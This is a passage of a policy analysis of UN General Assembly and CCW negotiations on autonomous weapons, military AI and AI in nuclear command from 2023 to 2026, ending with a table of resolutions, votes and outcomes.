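- **December 2023:** The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives 152 votes in favour; four states voted against.
- **December 2024:** It ordered informal talks in New York for 2025, open to non-governmental organisations as well as to all member states. The vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Klare, in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.
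- **December 2025:** It urged the CCW's parties to finish a set of elements for an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, quotes the text. The record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the vote as 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

The CCW moved more slowly. In November 2023 its parties gave a group of government experts until 2026 to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. A month earlier, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The Stop Killer Robots coalition complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the parties had committed themselves to three years of low ambition.

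At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024, Russia also refused to accept the rules of procedure without limits on observers, so the parties met informally, according to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The next annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks. The meeting mainly set dates for 2026.

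### The votes before the Review Conference

In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, said that governments would realistically miss Guterres's deadline. ThePrint reported that his group was struggling to agree even on non-binding elements. The draft under discussion relied on the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which leaves armies considerable room to decide what the context allows.

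The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told the parties (UN transcript). Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final text "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules. Brazil had asked for such rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria on behalf of the African countries.

On 29 October the Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a draft calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. Some newspapers described this as a General Assembly vote, but the ICRC attributes it to the First Committee.

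The list of opponents has changed since 2023. India voted against the first draft but was not among the five opponents in 2026. The United States supported the earliest resolutions but opposed the later ones. China has abstained, but says it favours a binding instrument when conditions are ripe. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China risks little by taking this position while other countries are blocking the treaty.

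A government's vote in New York is also an incomplete guide to its behaviour in Geneva. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Lex International, a philanthropic group that funds work on these weapons, still counted India among the main opponents of negotiations that September.

### How a few states kept out the word "negotiate"

The CCW's 128 parties met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners wanted the negotiations finished within a year. In early October the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.

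Under the CCW's consensus rule, one formal objection is enough to stop a proposal. In the First Committee, 163 governments had outvoted five. Four of those five, all but North Korea, are parties to the CCW, and any one of the four could have blocked a decision that the 163 wanted in Geneva.

On the first morning, Russia held up agreement on the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. The conference could not start its formal work without an agreed agenda. The president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, moved the dispute into closed consultations, which were still going on that evening and used up time in the five-day conference. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its conduct in Ukraine.

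The experts' mandate was ending in 2026, and a new one required consensus. If time had run out without one, the talks would have had no agreed future in the CCW, which would have troubled Austria and Brazil far more than Russia. The governments that wanted a treaty therefore had the stronger reason to give way as the last night went on.

They gave way shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Thoni said that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", so the parties agreed on another verb, which Yeni Şafak translates as "develop" and most English accounts give as "elaborate". The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. The parties must agree on both the text and the form by consensus, so an objector can still refuse either one.

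The disputed verb may matter less than the kind of agreement a mandate specifies and whether states can settle disputes by voting. In December 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later that work produced a binding treaty. The Assembly had specified a convention from the start, and it could settle disputes by voting. The CCW's parties specified only an "instrument", which could be a protocol or a set of voluntary principles, and they cannot outvote Russia. They had also used "elaborate" in 2021 without producing a treaty.

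Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

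Both descriptions are fair. The parties agreed in 2021 to discuss possible measures, in 2023 to discuss elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to discuss the instrument itself. That is progress, but it took five years, and no government gave up a weapon or accepted a limit on one during that time.

It is less clear how many governments shared Russia's position. Swiss public radio reported that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* summarises a Guardian report in which diplomats accused Russia of obstructing the talks in bad faith but said the American delegates had looked for a way to reach consensus. The Antena 3 article also says that European states were willing to consider a new protocol, but lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding text.

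These statements are consistent if the three countries would eventually accept a treaty but did not want to insist on one that week. In October, France had joined 50 countries in calling human control over the use of force "urgent", which is not quite a call for a treaty. If this reading is right, Russia's objection may have spared some other governments from having to choose. The published accounts do not show whether it is right, because most of the bargaining was private. On the last day, the delegation from Egypt, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, shouted at the president over the exclusion of non-parties.

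### Military AI and nuclear command

Besides autonomous weapons, armies use AI to choose targets for human approval, plan operations and sort intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea brought these wider uses to the First Committee in November 2024, in the draft that only Russia and North Korea opposed. The draft encouraged states to address the risks and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on uses other than autonomous weapons. According to the UN, it also asked states to voluntarily share what they had learned with developing countries.

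After the Secretary-General delivered his report, the Assembly voted on 1 December 2025 to hold informal exchanges about it in Geneva, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The exchanges were to last three days in 2026, and UN officials were to summarise them for the Assembly that autumn.

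The United States voted against the resolution, having voted yes in 2024, even though three days of informal talks are a mild step by UN standards. Its delegation said that the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, the Arms Control Association reported. As with the Scientific Panel, the United States objected to where the talks might lead, which implies that American officials take seriously the idea that non-binding texts lead to binding ones.

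On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a text proposed by Mexico on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. It demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. This is one of the most specific sentences about AI in any UN text, but it is only a recommendation.

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* took the opposition of nuclear-armed states as a sign of "grave danger". That reading may be too simple. Britain, France and the United States had promised in a 2022 joint statement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Mexico's text covers all of command, control and communications, which includes much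 more than the decision to launch. A government could accept human control of the launch and still not want the Assembly to tell it how to run its early-warning software.

Even so, the states with nuclear weapons did not support the resolution, which is the UN's clearest statement on the subject. It requires no change from most of the 118 states that voted for it, because they have no nuclear weapons.

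### Whether non-binding texts prepare treaties or replace them

Diplomats who defend these resolutions say that non-binding texts lead to treaties. For example, the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in December 1963, and much of it became binding a little over three years later in the Outer Space Treaty. The two covenants that followed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 18 years. On this view, a non-binding text lets governments try out wording with little risk, and makes it harder for them to claim later that the subject is too new or too vague for law.

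The ICRC applied this argument to autonomous weapons in August 2026. It judged the experts' draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument, although nobody had agreed to turn them into one. The argument has some force, because after more than a decade governments share a vocabulary for these weapons and have a text they adopted by consensus, which negotiators could build on.

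Reaching Critical Will holds the opposite view. It wrote that the 2023 mandate's heavily qualified wording was designed to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations" without getting there, and its report on that year's CCW meeting blamed governments intent on developing the weapons. Governments have sometimes adopted non-binding texts in place of binding ones. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, they could not agree on a forest treaty and adopted non-binding principles instead. They adopted a second non-binding text on forests in 2007, and there is still no global forest treaty.

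Talks on space led to a treaty and talks on forests led to a non-binding text, and the difference seems to lie mainly in what the most important governments wanted. The Soviet Union and the United States both supported the 1963 principles on space, so it was relatively easy to write them into a treaty. On forests, countries with large timber industries and countries that wanted to protect trees disagreed about the substance, and a non-binding text let them stop arguing without resolving their disagreement. Talks on autonomous weapons look more like those on forests so far, because Russia and the United States dispute whether there should be new law as well as what it should say.

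But Russia would not have accepted a treaty in November even if the CCW had had no softer mandate to adopt, so soft texts are not necessarily the obstacle. The delay comes from the treaty's supporters, who can stay in the CCW as long as its talks produce something. If the talks had produced nothing, more of them might have left to negotiate elsewhere.

Governments have taken stalled weapons talks out of consensus forums before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Some governments also left the CCW's slow talks and wrote treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The 163 votes of October 2026 would be more than enough to open negotiations through the Assembly. Stop Killer Robots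 (2026) had already urged states to use that committee session to declare that they intend to begin negotiating.

Supporters therefore stay in the CCW mostly because they want Russia and the United States inside the treaty, not because of votes. Neither country has joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions or become a party to the arms trade treaty. Such treaties can still change behaviour, since an army that buys fewer landmines lays fewer, but members may leave when they feel threatened. ThePrint noted that several European countries had recently left the landmine ban because they feared Russia.

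Human Rights Watch (2026) argued before the conference that only negotiations with a deadline were credible, since some states had used the consensus rule to obstruct talks. That argument looks stronger after the conference. The new mandate sets a 2028 date only for a recommendation, and Russia or the United States can prevent the expert group from making one, so the date puts very little pressure on either of them.

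No government has put a draft treaty on frontier models before the Assembly, so resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 on civilian AI have not replaced one. Nor have they prepared for one by asking for a further step each year, as the autonomous weapons resolutions have. The Assembly's next steps on civilian AI, the Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325, created forums for discussion. The Scientific Panel could still supply the evidence for a treaty, as could the common understandings due in 2027 if they are specific.

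The table sets out the main texts.

| Text | Date | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Legal force | What it requires | What has been done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons | 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Recommendation | A report on governments' views | The Secretary-General published it in 2024 |
| Resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI | 21 March 2024 | No vote | Recommendation | National safeguards; no AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Diplomats reuse its wording; little national action is traceable to it |
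| Resolution 78/311 on capacity-building | 1 July 2024 | No vote | Recommendation | Help for developing countries | China promised workshops and founded a group with Zambia |
| First text on military AI | November 2024, in committee | 165–2–6 | Recommendation | Voluntary cooperation; a report on governments' views | The Secretary-General delivered the report |
| Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Recommendation | Informal talks open to all states | The UN held them in New York in May 2025 |
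| Resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue | 26 August 2025 | No vote | Sets up UN bodies; no duty on states to follow their advice | A scientific panel and a yearly meeting | The Panel has reported and the Dialogue has met once |
| Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Recommendation | Completion of the elements of an instrument | CCW experts adopted a weakened set in September 2026 |
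| Second text on military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Recommendation | Informal exchanges in Geneva | The UN scheduled three days for 2026 |
| Text on AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Recommendation | Human control and oversight | Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it |
| First Committee draft on autonomous weapons | 29 October 2026 | 163–5–9 | Draft recommendation | Negotiation of an instrument | The CCW's parties would not agree to "negotiate" |
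| CCW mandate on autonomous weapons | 21 November 2026 | Consensus | Directs the expert group; sets no limit on weapons | An instrument and advice on its legal form by 2028 | Work begins in 2027 |
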